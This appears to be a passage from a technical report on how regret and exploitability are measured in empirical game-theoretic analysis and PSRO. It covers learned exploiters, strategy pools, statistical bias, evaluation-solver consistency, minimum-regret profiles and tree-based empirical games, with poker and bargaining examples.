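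Naboulsi takes this as evidence that the trained policies are less exploitable than the naive bidder, but calls the estimate a lower bound, not a proof of equilibrium. The evidence is suggestive but has two gaps. The reliable range shrank between one and three signals, and nobody knows where it ends at eight. The extra training was also tested only on the two opponents that were easy to exploit, and the exploiter may need much more training to find a flaw in a policy that is nearly right. Mixing in random play spreads mistakes across the whole game, whereas a trained network may have a few rare and specific ones.

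### Trying strategies from a pool

The third substitute uses strategies that already exist. Researchers comparing several PSRO variants can pool the strategies from all the runs into one empirical game, the combined game, and let players deviate to any strategy in it. This requires no further training, but researchers must simulate the missing payoffs.

Wang and colleagues tested this approach in Leduc poker, where they could also compute exact best responses. They ran PSRO with three solvers: Nash equilibrium, the equal mixture that reproduces fictitious play, and projected replicator dynamics, which searches for an equilibrium but keeps a small probability on every strategy. They ran each solver three times with 150 strategies per run, which gave each player $3 \times 3 \times 150 = 1{,}350$ strategies. The separate runs supply only about 200,000 of the combined game's roughly 1.8 million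 payoff entries.

They then scored the Nash equilibria of each method's empirical games in two ways, by exact best response and by the best deviation in the pool. Regret in the pool can't exceed exact regret, and it was much lower throughout. Profiles from fictitious play had clearly higher regret than the others against exact best responses but lower regret in the pool, so an analyst with only the pool would have ranked the worst method first.

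The pool can reverse a ranking because it underestimates regret by different amounts for different profiles. In the three-strategy game from the previous section, suppose method A has produced only strategy 1 and method B only strategy 2, so the pool lacks strategy 3.

| Method | Profile | Regret in the pool | Regret in the true game | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both play 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
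| B | Both play 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Method B looks perfect because the pool lacks the one strategy that exploits it, while the pool does contain a strategy that beats method A. If every method's regret were too low by the same amount, the ranking would still be correct.

Wang and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in Leduc poker. Fictitious play trains against an equal mixture, which may make its strategies harder for those from the other two methods to exploit, though an exact best response could still exploit them. Apart from sampling error, a player cannot gain by switching from a run's final equilibrium to another strategy from the same run, so the measured regret depends entirely on what the other runs happened to find.

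Adding stronger strategies to the pool may not solve the problem, because strong strategies do not always exploit opponents well. In *Approximate exploitability*, a near-equilibrium strategy for Leduc poker played a highly exploitable agent and won only 30% of what a best response would have won. An equilibrium strategy protects its player against every opponent but does not target a particular opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move equally often only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock.

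Head-to-head matches have the same weakness, since a match against one opponent tests only one deviation. They are still the standard measure in the largest games, according to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reports exact exploitability only for its mid-sized games.

Learned exploiters can also reverse a ranking. If one method's profiles are harder to learn against, perhaps because they mix many policies and make the rewards noisier, the exploiter will find less of their regret. A fair comparison requires giving every method the same exploiter with the same training budget, but the slack can still differ between methods.

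### Weak exploiters and noisy payoffs

A weak exploiter misses profitable deviations, so the measured regret is too low. The payoffs of simulated games also vary by chance, which can make the estimate too high or too low. Simulating more games reduces this noise but does not correct the error from a weak exploiter.

Researchers can detect a weak exploiter by training it for longer and checking whether its gain keeps rising. If it does, the original estimate was too low. If it levels off, the exploiter may have found the best response or may be stuck, so it helps to repeat the training with different random seeds and algorithms. If the gains vary widely between seeds, even the largest may be too low. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three different kinds of exploiter against each policy and reports the largest gain.

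Testing with a different algorithm is especially important in PSRO, where a learner has already helped build the profile being tested. If that learner cannot find a certain kind of deviation, it will not add the deviation to the strategy set, and it will also miss it if used for the test. This makes the profile worse and lowers its measured regret.

Calibrating a learned best response on a smaller version of the game gives the most direct evidence of its quality, as in Naboulsi's auctions. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) does this for an agent that learns to exploit weak poker players. In two small poker games, it divides the agent's winnings by the exact best-response value, which makes results comparable across opponents with very different weaknesses.

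Noise is easier to quantify. The estimated gain is the difference between two averages, the deviation's payoff and the original strategy's payoff. If individual payoffs have standard deviations $s_d$ and $s_0$ and each average comes from $n$ separate games, the standard error of the gain is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_d^2 + s_0^2}{n}}.$$

With standard deviations of 5 chips and 10,000 games each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07 chips. An estimated gain of 0.10 then has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.24, so there may be no gain. Halving the interval takes four times as many games. Lisý and Bowling shortened their intervals by about 20% without playing more hands, by dealing the same cards with the seats swapped and by averaging over all the hands the opponent could have held.

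The exploiter's training seeds and the evaluation games are separate sources of variation. An interval based on one exploiter's evaluation games shows how precisely that exploiter's gain was measured, but not how much a better exploiter would have gained.

Noise also biases the estimate upward when researchers pick the largest of several gains, because the exploiter with the highest score tends to have been lucky in its evaluation games. If the exploiters are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score will on average be 0.85 standard errors too high with three exploiters and 1.5 with ten.

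A large pool makes this worse. Suppose none of its 1,350 strategies is better than the one in the profile, each payoff is an average of 1,000 games, and individual payoffs have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is then about 0.03, but the largest estimated gain will average about 0.10, even though the true gain is zero. A combined game can therefore understate regret because it lacks some strategies and overstate regret because the largest estimated gain is partly luck, and the two errors need not cancel. Many empirical-game methods ignore the effect of luck because, as Wellman and colleagues note, they treat estimated payoffs as exact.

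Replacing negative estimates with zero adds a smaller upward bias. The replacement is reasonable, since a player can always keep its current strategy. But if the true gain is zero, it removes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones, so the estimate averages 0.4 standard errors per player.

Choosing the deviation on one set of games and measuring its gain on a new set removes the selection bias. The luck that helped the deviation get chosen does not carry over to the new games, so the new estimate equals the deviation's true gain on average. Because that true gain is a lower bound on regret, the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval supports a claim that regret is at least that large, like the 3,180 thousandths in Lisý and Bowling's test.

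Selection can bias results in the opposite direction when researchers tune the method under test. Picking the configuration with the lowest measured regret favors lucky runs and makes the method look better than it is. Rudolph and colleagues avoided this by testing 50 configurations of each algorithm with 3 seeds each, then rerunning the best 5 with 10 new seeds and reporting those results separately.

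### What a report of measured regret should state

A regret figure is hard to interpret without some account of the search behind it. A careful report should include:

- The profile tested, whether the figure is a sum, an average or a maximum over players, and the scale of the payoffs.
- Whether the best response was exact. If it was not, the figure should read "at least 0.12" and not "0.12".
- The exploiter's algorithm, its training budget for each player and the number of seeds, with the results of longer training on the profile being tested and not only on easier opponents.
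- How much of the exact regret the same exploiter finds in a smaller version of the game, for profiles about as close to equilibrium as the one being tested.
- The number of evaluation games, a confidence interval for the gain, and whether those games were separate from the ones used to select the deviation.
- For a comparison of methods, the exploiter's results for each method separately, and a check on whether the ranking changes with a stronger exploiter.

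When a search finds no profitable deviation, the report should give the smallest regret the exploiter could reliably have detected. In Naboulsi's three-signal auction, for example, an estimate of zero is compatible with a true exploitability of 0.008, and estimates become unreliable below about 0.10.

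## Choosing which profile to score

Even an empirical game with two strategies per player contains infinitely many profiles, because players can mix the two in any proportions. The reported regret therefore depends on the evaluation solver, which selects the profile to score, as well as on the strategies found in training. This matters most in comparisons. If researchers train two runs against different targets and also score them with different evaluation solvers, they can't tell which change caused the difference in regret.

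Wang and colleagues define solver-based regret as the true-game regret of the profile a given solver returns. If $X$ is the set of strategies found so far, $\hat{G}_X$ the empirical game over them and $M$ the solver, the solver-based regret is $\mathrm{Reg}(M(\hat{G}_X))$. Nash-based regret is the true-game regret of a Nash equilibrium of the empirical game, and uniform-based regret is that of the equal mixture of the strategies in $X$. Under Wang and colleagues' consistency rule, researchers who compare training targets must score every run with the same evaluation solver.

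### Two runs with the same strategies

Their first example shows what happens without the rule. The game is symmetric and zero-sum.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 0, 0 | −0.1, 0.1 | −3, 3 |
| Row plays 2 | 0.1, −0.1 | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Row plays 3 | 3, −3 | −2, 2 | 0, 0 |

At the true equilibrium both players use strategy 2, since against it strategy 1 earns −0.1 and strategy 3 earns −2. Two PSRO runs start with only strategy 1. The double oracle trains against Nash equilibria, and fictitious play trains against equal mixtures. The two players always have identical strategies here, so each earns 0 on average, and the profile's regret is twice what a best response would earn.

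In round 1, the only profile has both players playing strategy 1. The best response is strategy 3, which earns 3, so the regret is 6 and both runs add strategy 3.

In round 2 both runs hold strategies 1 and 3. Strategy 3 does better than strategy 1 whatever the opponent does, so at the Nash equilibrium both players use it. Strategy 2 earns 2 against it, which gives a regret of 4. Against the equal mixture, the three strategies earn:

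- Strategy 1: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5
- Strategy 2: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.05
- Strategy 3: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5

The best response earns 1.5, so the equal mixture has a regret of 3. If researchers score each run with its own solver, fictitious play appears better than the double oracle, with a regret of 3 rather than 4, although both have found the same strategies.

In round 3 the double oracle adds strategy 2, its best response to strategy 3. Its empirical game now contains the true equilibrium, and its regret is 0. Fictitious play adds a second copy of strategy 3, the best response to its equal mixture. Strategy 3 now has two thirds of the weight, and the uniform-based regret drops from 3 to 2.73 even though the set of strategies has not changed. Fictitious play doesn't add strategy 2 until the next round.

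| Round | Double oracle holds | Fictitious play holds | Nash-based regret (double oracle / fictitious play) | Uniform-based regret (double oracle / fictitious play) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 0 / 4 | 1.4 / 2.73 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 / 0 | 1.4 / 2.05 |

Either of the last two columns gives a fair comparison in round 2, but the uniform-based figures are a poor measure because they stay well above zero after the true equilibrium has entered the empirical game. From round 3 on, the uniform-based regret of fictitious play in round $n$ is $8.2/n$, so it is still 0.08 after a hundred rounds. In round 4 the two runs get different scores for the same three strategies, because fictitious play holds two copies of strategy 3.

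Wang and colleagues found the same effect in a random zero-sum game with 100 strategies per player, averaging results over ten starting points. When they scored each method with its own solver, fictitious play led for about the first 30 rounds, then the double oracle overtook it. Better measurements, described below, showed that the early lead came from the profile they scored and not from better strategies.

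### The same comparison in poker

They then made the same comparison in Leduc poker and in Kuhn poker, which has a three-card deck and 12 information sets, adding projected replicator dynamics as a third training target.

In Leduc poker, projected replicator dynamics appeared far ahead of the double oracle when each method was scored by its own solver, but there was little difference when both were scored by Nash-based regret. When Wang and colleagues scored both with projected replicator dynamics, the two improved at similar rates early on, and then projected replicator dynamics kept a small, steady lead. They regard this comparison as the best evidence because that solver found profiles with lower regret than the Nash solver did, even in the double oracle's own empirical games. Most of the apparent advantage came from scoring a better profile, which was also available to the double oracle.

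In Kuhn poker the error was in the opposite direction and hid progress. Fictitious play's uniform-based regret was still far from zero after a hundred rounds, but its Nash-based regret fell much faster from about round 20. The run had therefore found the important strategies long before its own solver gave them enough weight. Double oracle still did better than fictitious play under Nash-based regret in both games.

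Under uniform scoring, the double oracle's regret in Leduc poker also rose over much of the run, as if adding strategies made the game model worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that many of its later strategies are good at exploiting the current equilibrium but are poor poker strategies in general. Such a strategy is useful in the empirical game because it rules out solutions that it can exploit, even if it isn't part of the final solution. The equal mixture, however, gives it the same weight as any other strategy.

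Wang and colleagues read code and repeated experiments, and found that published work had often broken the rule. The PSRO code released with OpenSpiel scored each method with its own training solver, as did a 2020 paper by Muller and colleagues and the 2017 paper by Lanctot and colleagues that introduced PSRO. A paper from Wellman's own group had plots with the same problem, although it was not mainly about how to choose new strategies. The problem was also visible in the curves, because fictitious play's Nash-based regret swings widely from round to round while its uniform-based regret falls smoothly.

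More recent work does not always follow the rule. Wang and Wellman followed it in 2023 when they tested regularized replicator dynamics, their solver that stops searching for an equilibrium once regret inside the empirical game falls below a threshold. In Leduc poker they scored every method with that solver, and the runs trained with it still improved faster than those trained with double oracle or projected replicator dynamics.

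*Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2024) extends the rule to a different measure, the total payoff to both players in a bargaining game. It computes five kinds of profile in the final empirical game of each run, including a Nash equilibrium, the equal mixture and the pure profile with the highest total payoff. Training against Nash equilibria with an objective that also rewarded the product of the two players' payoffs gave the highest total payoff for all five. A ranking that holds under several evaluation solvers is less likely to result from the choice of solver. Other recent papers, discussed below, compare strategy sets by their best profile or compare whole algorithms by their output.

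### The best profile an empirical game contains

There is a way to score a strategy set without favoring any particular solver, which is to look for the profile in the empirical game that has the lowest regret in the true game. This is the minimum-regret constrained profile, or MRCP, a concept that Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman introduced in 2010:

$$\bar{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma \in \Delta(X)} \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma).$$

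Here $\Delta(X)$ is the set of mixed profiles that use only strategies in $X$, and $\mathrm{Reg}$ is still true-game regret. In the earlier three-strategy game, the empirical equilibrium had a regret of 10, and the MRCP is the profile with a regret of 4.

In the example above, the MRCP in round 2 plays strategy 3 with probability 29/49, or about 0.59, and strategy 1 otherwise. If a player uses strategy 3 with probability $q$ and strategy 1 otherwise, an opponent earns $0.1 + 1.9q$ with strategy 2 and $3 - 3q$ with strategy 3. The opponent's best payoff is lowest where these are equal, at $q = 29/49$. The opponent can then earn 1.22, and the profile's regret is 2.45, compared with 3 for the equal mixture and 4 for the equilibrium. Over the four rounds, the MRCP's regret is 6, 2.45, 0 and 0 for the double oracle and 6, 2.45, 2.45 and 0 for fictitious play. The regret falls when a useful strategy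 is added, but stays the same when fictitious play adds a copy of a strategy it already has.

Two properties make the MRCP a good benchmark. First, its regret never rises as the strategy set grows, because all the earlier profiles remain available. Second, its regret is zero exactly when the empirical game contains a Nash equilibrium of the true game, meaning that $X$ includes every strategy the equilibrium uses. This follows because regret is never negative, and a profile has zero regret if and only if it is a true equilibrium.

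Nash-based regret has neither property. It rose from 6 to 8 to 10 as the analyst added strategies in the four-strategy game at the start of the report. A Nash solver can also miss a true equilibrium that the empirical game contains. Suppose strategies A and B always tie, C beats A by 1, and B beats C by 1. In an empirical game with only A and B, every payoff is zero, so every profile is an equilibrium. The solver may return the profile where both players play A, which has a regret of 2 in the true game, although the profile where both play B is a true equilibrium. Two runs with the same strategies could get different scores if the solver broke the tie differently. Applying the rule strictly therefore means fixing the solver's starting point and tie-breaking as well as which solver is used.

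Wang and colleagues compared the two measures on random matrix games, where they could approximate the MRCP well. The MRCP's regret fell much more smoothly than Nash-based regret, and both measures ranked the double oracle and fictitious play in the same order. The gap between the measures was large early on and shrank as the runs approached a true equilibrium. The choice of profile therefore matters most in the middle of a run, which is where a run ends if its budget is too small to reach equilibrium.

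### The cost of finding it

Finding the MRCP takes a lot of computation because the search has to compute true-game regret for every profile it tries, and each regret calculation requires a best response for every player. A search can require thousands of these calculations. If each best response takes a new reinforcement learning run, the search takes far more computation than building the empirical game did. The search is also non-convex in general, so it can stop at a profile that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall.

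Wang and colleagues used the amoeba method, a standard way to minimize a function using only its values. It keeps a small set of test profiles and repeatedly replaces the worst with a new one on the far side of the others' average. The new point may have negative probabilities, which would make it an invalid profile. Jordan and colleagues had dealt with this by shortening the step. Wang and colleagues instead move the point to the nearest valid profile, which worked better in Kuhn poker. An earlier version of their paper also reports results for five empirical games with nine strategies per player, where the average regret was 0.36 with their method, 0.48 with the older one and 0.49 for the Nash equilibrium. In one of these games, the older search clearly failed, because it returned a profile with a regret of 0.26 when it could have returned the Nash equilibrium, which had a regret of 0.21.

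They also tried an approximation that takes less computation. A deviating player must use one strategy against the whole mixture of opponents, so the gain cannot exceed the average gain from best-responding to each opposing strategy separately. This average is an upper bound on regret, and minimizing it requires only one best response for each opposing strategy in the empirical game. In two-player zero-sum games, minimizing the sum of the players' bounds always gives a pure profile, which may be a poor choice, so they minimized the larger of the two bounds instead.

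They tested this on 30 empirical games drawn from zero-sum games with 200 strategies per player and payoffs between −1,000 and 1,000. The average regret was 222 for the MRCP, 314 for the approximation and 470 for the Nash equilibrium. The choice of profile therefore matters a lot, since the Nash equilibrium had more than twice the regret of the MRCP, the best available profile. The approximation helps on average but is not reliable for any one game, as it did worse than the Nash equilibrium in six of the 30.

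The MRCP is much easier to find in two-player zero-sum games, because each player's half of the profile can be found separately by minimizing the most that an opponent could earn against it, and that problem is convex. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. They call the MRCP's regret "population exploitability" and average it over the players rather than summing it. It is their main measure for every method they compare, which satisfies the consistency rule.

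Exact calculation takes too much computation in 13-card Goofspiel, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the measure by adjusting the mixture to lose less against the current exploiter while the exploiter keeps learning to beat the mixture. After about 154 million training steps, the estimates were 0.046 for their own method, 0.193 for PSRO with Nash equilibria, 0.230 with equal mixtures and 0.366 with projected replicator dynamics. The measure suits their method, which chooses new strategies by estimating the same quantity, but their method also ended with the lowest exploitability by the conventional measure.

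Estimates of this kind contain two errors that push in opposite directions. An imperfect search for the profile makes the regret too high, because it may miss a better profile. A weak exploiter makes it too low, as the previous section explained. The search can make the second error worse because it favors profiles that the exploiter handles badly, whether or not they are close to equilibrium. Training a new exploiter against the final profile removes this selection effect. Zhang and colleagues say that extending their approach beyond two-player zero-sum games is difficult because the problem no longer splits in this way.

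### Picking an evaluation solver

When the MRCP is out of reach, Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the evaluation solver by its results. Researchers take a set of candidate solvers, usually the ones they are comparing as training targets. They run each candidate on every empirical game from every run, compute the true-game regret of the profiles it returns, and choose the solver with the lowest total:

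$$M^* = \arg\min_{M} \sum_{r}\sum_{t} \mathrm{Reg}\big(M(\hat{G}_{X_{r,t}})\big),$$

where $X_{r,t}$ is the strategy set of run $r$ after round $t$. They then use $M^*$ to score all the runs. The reasoning is that no profile in an empirical game can have a lower regret than the MRCP, so the solver with the lowest regret comes closest to it. In Leduc poker this rule picked projected replicator dynamics over the Nash solver. If different solvers do best at different stages, researchers can choose a separate one for each round, as long as they apply it to every run in that round.

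The rule can only choose from its list of candidates, all of which may be far from the MRCP. Its choice can also depend on where the runs stop. Over the first three rounds of the example above, the Nash-based regrets of the two runs add up to 24 and the uniform-based regrets to 22.1, so the rule picks the uniform solver. With the fourth round included, the totals are 24 and 25.6, so it picks the Nash solver. If the rule is applied to each round separately, it picks the uniform solver in round 2 and the Nash solver in rounds 3 and 4.

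A more serious weakness is that one solver may come close to the MRCP in one run's games but not in another's. In round 3, scoring with the Nash solver gives the double oracle a regret of 0, which is correct, but gives fictitious play 4, when the MRCP's regret is 2.45. The ranking is correct but the gap is too large, even though the comparison follows the consistency rule. Scoring each empirical game by the lowest regret that any candidate achieves on it would give 0 and 2.73. This also applies the same rule to every run, and the result is always at least as close to the MRCP's regret as any single candidate's. However, it may make a run look better than it should if the run's own solver is among the candidates.

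The rule also needs reliable regret estimates. If a learned exploiter or a pool of strategies provides the estimates, the rule may pick a solver only because the test underestimates that solver's regret the most, as the pool did with fictitious play in Leduc poker.

### Scoring the profile that will be used

One can object that regret should be measured for the profile that somebody will actually use. A company that trains a poker program with fictitious play and then plays the equal mixture cares about the regret of that mixture. A better profile in the same strategy set doesn't help the company if finding it takes too much computation. Likewise, an economist who predicts that traders will play the Nash equilibrium of an empirical game should measure the regret of that equilibrium.

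Wang and colleagues accept part of this. They say that scoring each method by its own profile is appropriate when comparing the double oracle and fictitious play as online algorithms, whose output at each round is the strategy they would play. They object to using the result as evidence about which method finds better strategies. Someone who has run fictitious play in Kuhn poker for a hundred rounds can solve the final empirical game for a Nash equilibrium and, without adding any strategies, get a much better profile than the equal mixture. Scoring the run only by its equal mixture would therefore underrate fictitious play even for a practical user, unless that user cannot switch solvers.

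Which profile to score depends on what the researcher wants to know:

| Question | Profile to score | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Which training target finds better strategies? | The MRCP, or the output of one evaluation solver for all runs | The evaluation solver |
| Which complete algorithm gives a less exploitable result? | Each algorithm's own final output | The training budget |
| Which solver gets the most out of a given strategy set? | Each solver's output on the same empirical game | The strategies |

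Li and colleagues mostly address the second question. They let each algorithm return its own profile after 100 rounds and compare the exploitability of those profiles across 18 games. This tests whole algorithms fairly, but the results alone cannot show whether a winning algorithm found better strategies or combined them better. Their follow-up experiments separate the two. The AlphaEvolve search had settled on a training solver that returned the average of the mixtures it computed along the way and an evaluation solver that returned only the last one.

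When Li and colleagues scored the runs with the training solver instead, exploitability fell by about 40% on the four games used in the search and by about 5% on the other 14. The strategies stayed the same, because the evaluation solver has no influence on training and the experiments involve no randomness, so the entire difference came from the choice of profile. When they used the evaluation solver for both training and scoring, exploitability on the other 14 games rose to about 3.5 times its original level. This second experiment follows the consistency rule, so the increase shows that the training solver had led to better strategies. These figures are averages on a logarithmic scale that leave out the most extreme games, so individual games may differ.

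## Building the empirical game as a tree, and the errors this brings

Every evaluation solver works from the empirical game, so an error in that game affects all of them. Tree-exploiting PSRO, or TE-PSRO, replaces the usual payoff table with a small game tree. The tree makes better use of simulation data and lets a player combine parts of different strategies. But researchers must decide which moves and chance events to keep, and that decision can change the regret they measure.

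### What a payoff table leaves out

*XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to show a drawback of treating each strategy as a single choice. Player 1 picks one of two copies of rock-paper-scissors, both players learn which copy it is, and they then move at the same time. Player 2 has only six moves, three in each copy, but nine complete plans, such as "rock in the first copy, paper in the second". A table needs a separate entry for each plan. When McAleer and colleagues ran PSRO with exact best responses from random starting points, it added all nine plans in 122 of 150 trials. With ten copies, player 2 would have 30 moves and 59,049 plans. A tree that includes rock, paper and scissors at each of player 2's information sets already contains every plan.

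A table also wastes data, because the simulator plays through each chance event and move but the table keeps only the final payoffs. If two strategies differ only late in the game, the runs of one contain information about the early part of the other, and the table cannot use it.

Finally, a table has no positions, so it has no subgames. An analyst with only a table cannot check whether a solution would still be an equilibrium if play started partway through the game, or train new strategies against subgame-perfect equilibria.

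### One epoch of TE-PSRO

In 2022, Konicki and colleagues built trees that kept only some of the true game's chance events. Their 2025 version can also drop most of what the players observe. Its main example is a bargaining game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pool of items. Each player privately knows how much it values the items and its outside offer, which is what it will receive if the talks fail. With each proposal, a player may reveal whether its outside offer is high or low.

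An epoch starts like any round of PSRO. The meta-strategy solver picks a target profile from the tree, and the program trains a network for each player against that profile.

1. The program saves each trained network under a label, such as $\pi_3$, which Konicki and colleagues call an abstract policy.
2. The program adds the label as a new action at up to $M$ of that player's information sets in the tree.
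3. The simulator plays the new combinations of strategies. The program records the payoffs, along with any new information sets that play has reached.

A map $\phi$ takes a player's detailed information state in the simulator and returns the matching information set in the tree. In bargaining, one information set in the tree might record only that player 2's outside offer is low and that player 1 has made a proposal without revealing its own signal. If the pool holds two items of each of three types, player 1 can propose 27 different divisions, and all of them lead to this one information set. The tree treats these divisions as identical, but the network that player 2 selects there may accept one and reject another.

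The player uses the selected network until its next information set in the tree. If the tree ends before the game does, the player normally keeps using the last network it selected, which Konicki and colleagues call the default policy. In later epochs, the program can replace such an ending with a new information set. The tree therefore gets deeper as well as wider, and in bargaining each expansion adds at most one negotiation turn.

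### Where to add a new response

The program chooses the $M$ information sets by estimating how much the new network would help at each one. If $\tilde\sigma^*$ is the target profile and $\pi_j^*$ is player $j$'s new network, the gain at information set $I$ is

$$\Gamma_I = r(I,\tilde\sigma^*)\,\Big(U_j\big(\tilde\sigma^*|_{I\to\pi_j^*},\,I\big) - U_j(\tilde\sigma^*, I)\Big).$$

The expression in the large brackets is how much player $j$ gains in expected payoff, once play has reached $I$, by using the new network there and following the target everywhere else. The factor $r(I,\tilde\sigma^*)$ is the probability that play reaches $I$ under the target.

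The program then draws information sets at random, each with probability proportional to $e^{\Gamma_I}$ (the softmax rule). The example below uses invented numbers. Its last column shows the effect of multiplying every payoff in the game by ten.

| Information set | Chance of reaching it | Improvement there | Gain | Chance of selection | Chance if payoffs are ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
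| First | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 34% | 26% |
| Second | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 38% | 71% |
| Third | 0 | 5 | 0 | 28% | 4% |

The softmax rule chooses almost at random when payoffs are small and nearly always picks the largest gain when they are large, so the payoff scale affects how the tree grows. Konicki and colleagues fixed the softmax temperature, which controls how strongly the rule favors large gains, at 1 for their bargaining runs, where the whole pool is worth 10 to each player.

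At the third set, the new network would improve the player's payoff by 5, more than anywhere else, but the gain is zero because the target never leads there. Such sets can receive a better response only because the softmax rule is random.

Without the limit, the tree grows too quickly to use. Konicki and colleagues report that adding each new network at every information set would produce 3,000 to 4,000 information sets after five epochs. With the limit, the trees grew faster for larger $M$ but stayed manageable over many epochs. In bargaining, the maximum memory used by any run was between 5 and 12 gigabytes, depending on the setting, and the longest run took between 3 and 38 hours. PSRO with a payoff table needed up to 20 gigabytes and 80 hours.

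The simulation budget is also fixed, at 100 games per epoch for bargaining, and the program divides it equally among the new strategy combinations, so if there are 50, each gets two games. A larger $M$ covers more of the game sooner but leaves less data for each path. Konicki and colleagues suggest this is why the largest value they tried, 16, did worse than 4 or 8.

Extensive-form double oracle (XDO) also mixes strategies at every information set, but it keeps the original game's information sets and restricts only the actions, allowing those that some strategy found so far would choose. In Leduc poker, XDO had lower exploitability after 7 rounds than PSRO had after 150. McAleer and colleagues prove that XDO needs at most as many rounds as the game has information sets, while the best known bound on the number of rounds for PSRO grows exponentially with the number of information sets.

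Fewer rounds do not always mean less computation. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) points out that XDO halves its accuracy threshold each time it reaches that threshold, so each stage of solving takes about four times as many iterations as the one before. In the worst case, the total is exponential in the number of information sets. XDO is also limited to two-player zero-sum games, while Konicki and colleagues apply TE-PSRO to bargaining, where both players can gain from a deal.

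### Estimating payoffs on a tree

Where a table averages only a profile's own runs, a tree lets the program estimate each ending's payoff and each chance probability separately, using every run that passed through the relevant part of the tree. It then combines them:

$$\hat U_j(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \hat u_j(t)\;\prod_{k} r_k(t,\sigma_k)\;\prod_{(h,e)} \frac{m_{he}}{m_h}.$$

Here $t$ is a terminal node of the tree, $\hat u_j(t)$ is player $j$'s average payoff over the runs that ended there, and $r_k(t,\sigma_k)$ is the probability that player $k$ makes the choices leading to $t$. The last product is over the chance events $h$ on the way to $t$, where $m_h$ is the number of runs that reached $h$ and $m_{he}$ is the number of those in which outcome $e$ followed.

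The 2022 paper's example uses the small game introduced earlier, in which player 1 moves, a chance event produces A or B, and player 2 responds. Ten runs of one profile give player 1 payoffs of 99, 95, 100, 96, 95, 100, 92, 95, 93 and 94. Event A occurred in the first six runs and B in the last four. The table estimate is the average of all ten, 95.9.

The tree separates the two outcomes. The average is 97.5 after A and 93.5 after B. The program also has ten runs of another profile, in which player 1 makes the same move but player 2 responds differently. A occurred in five of those. Since player 2 moves after the chance event, its strategy cannot affect the chance of A, and the program can pool all 20 runs to estimate it as $(6+5)/20 = 0.55$. The tree estimate is

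$$0.55 \times 97.5 + 0.45 \times 93.5 = 95.7.$$

We can't tell from the example whether 95.7 is closer to the truth, because the true payoff isn't given. Konicki and colleagues prove that both estimates are correct on average, so the tree's advantage is that its estimates vary less. If the true chance of A is 0.55, random variation in how often A occurs adds a standard error of about 0.63 to an estimate from ten runs and about 0.44 to one that pools 20.

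Their main theorem concerns the largest payoff error over all players and all profiles in the restricted set, meaning the strategies found so far. If the payoff noise has standard deviation $s$ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and the simulator plays each profile $m$ times, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the largest error is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{table}} = \sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2K/\delta)}{m}}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{tree}} = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{table}}}{\sqrt{c}},$$

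where $K$ is the number of profiles times the number of players. The factor $c$ is the number of profiles in the restricted set whose runs share the first step of a path through the tree. It can be as small as 1, in which case the tree has no advantage, or as large as the order of one player's number of strategies. With two players, 100 profiles, 500 runs of each, a standard deviation of 1 and 95% confidence, the table's bound is about 0.19. If $c$ is 10, the tree's bound is about 0.06.

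The worked example suggests that the factor overstates the improvement. Both profiles start with the same move by player 1, so $c$ is 2 and the error bound should shrink by about 29%. But the second profile's runs reach different endings, so they improve only the estimate of the chance event, not the averages of 97.5 and 93.5. The proof treats all $c \times m$ runs as samples of the same payoff, which is reasonable only if the profiles also share most of their endings. The theorem compares upper bounds on the error, and the actual improvement depends on how much of their paths the profiles share.

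### Three sources of true-game regret

A solution of the empirical game can have regret in the true game because the payoffs are noisy, because useful strategies are missing, or because the tree leaves out information that a player could have used. To separate these, write $\hat\Sigma_j$ for player $j$'s strategies in the empirical game and $\Sigma_j$ for all its strategies in the true game. Then

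$$\mathrm{Reg}_j(\sigma) = \underbrace{\max_{\hat\Sigma_j} U_j(\cdot,\sigma_{-j}) - U_j(\sigma)}_{\text{inside gain}} \;+\; \underbrace{\max_{\Sigma_j} U_j(\cdot,\sigma_{-j}) - \max_{\hat\Sigma_j} U_j(\cdot,\sigma_{-j})}_{\text{outside gain}}.$$

All payoffs here are true payoffs, not estimates. The inside gain is what the player could gain by switching to a strategy the model already contains. This gain would be zero if the estimates were exact and the solver found an exact equilibrium. The outside gain is the extra amount available from strategies the model lacks. It can't be negative because enlarging the set of deviations can never lower the regret of a fixed profile, as Wellman and colleagues note.

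Noise affects the inside gain directly. Missing strategies produce an outside gain, and so does coarsened information, even when the networks are good. In the earlier best-response example, player 2 earned most by playing "up" after A and "down" after B. Suppose PSRO has trained one network that always plays up and one that always plays down, and the model omits the chance event. Player 2 must pick a network without knowing whether A or B occurred. Always playing up earns 1.5 and always playing down earns 2.0, so no mixture earns more than 2.0. If the tree includes the chance event, player 2 can pick "up" after A and "down" after B and earn 2.6. Omitting the event prevents this combination and lowers player 2's payoff by up to 0.6, even though the model has the right payoffs for both networks.

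Researchers can tell the three sources apart by changing one thing at a time and measuring regret again.

| Suspected source | What to change | What to keep | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy payoffs | Simulate the same strategies many more times and solve again | The strategies and the tree | Regret falls |
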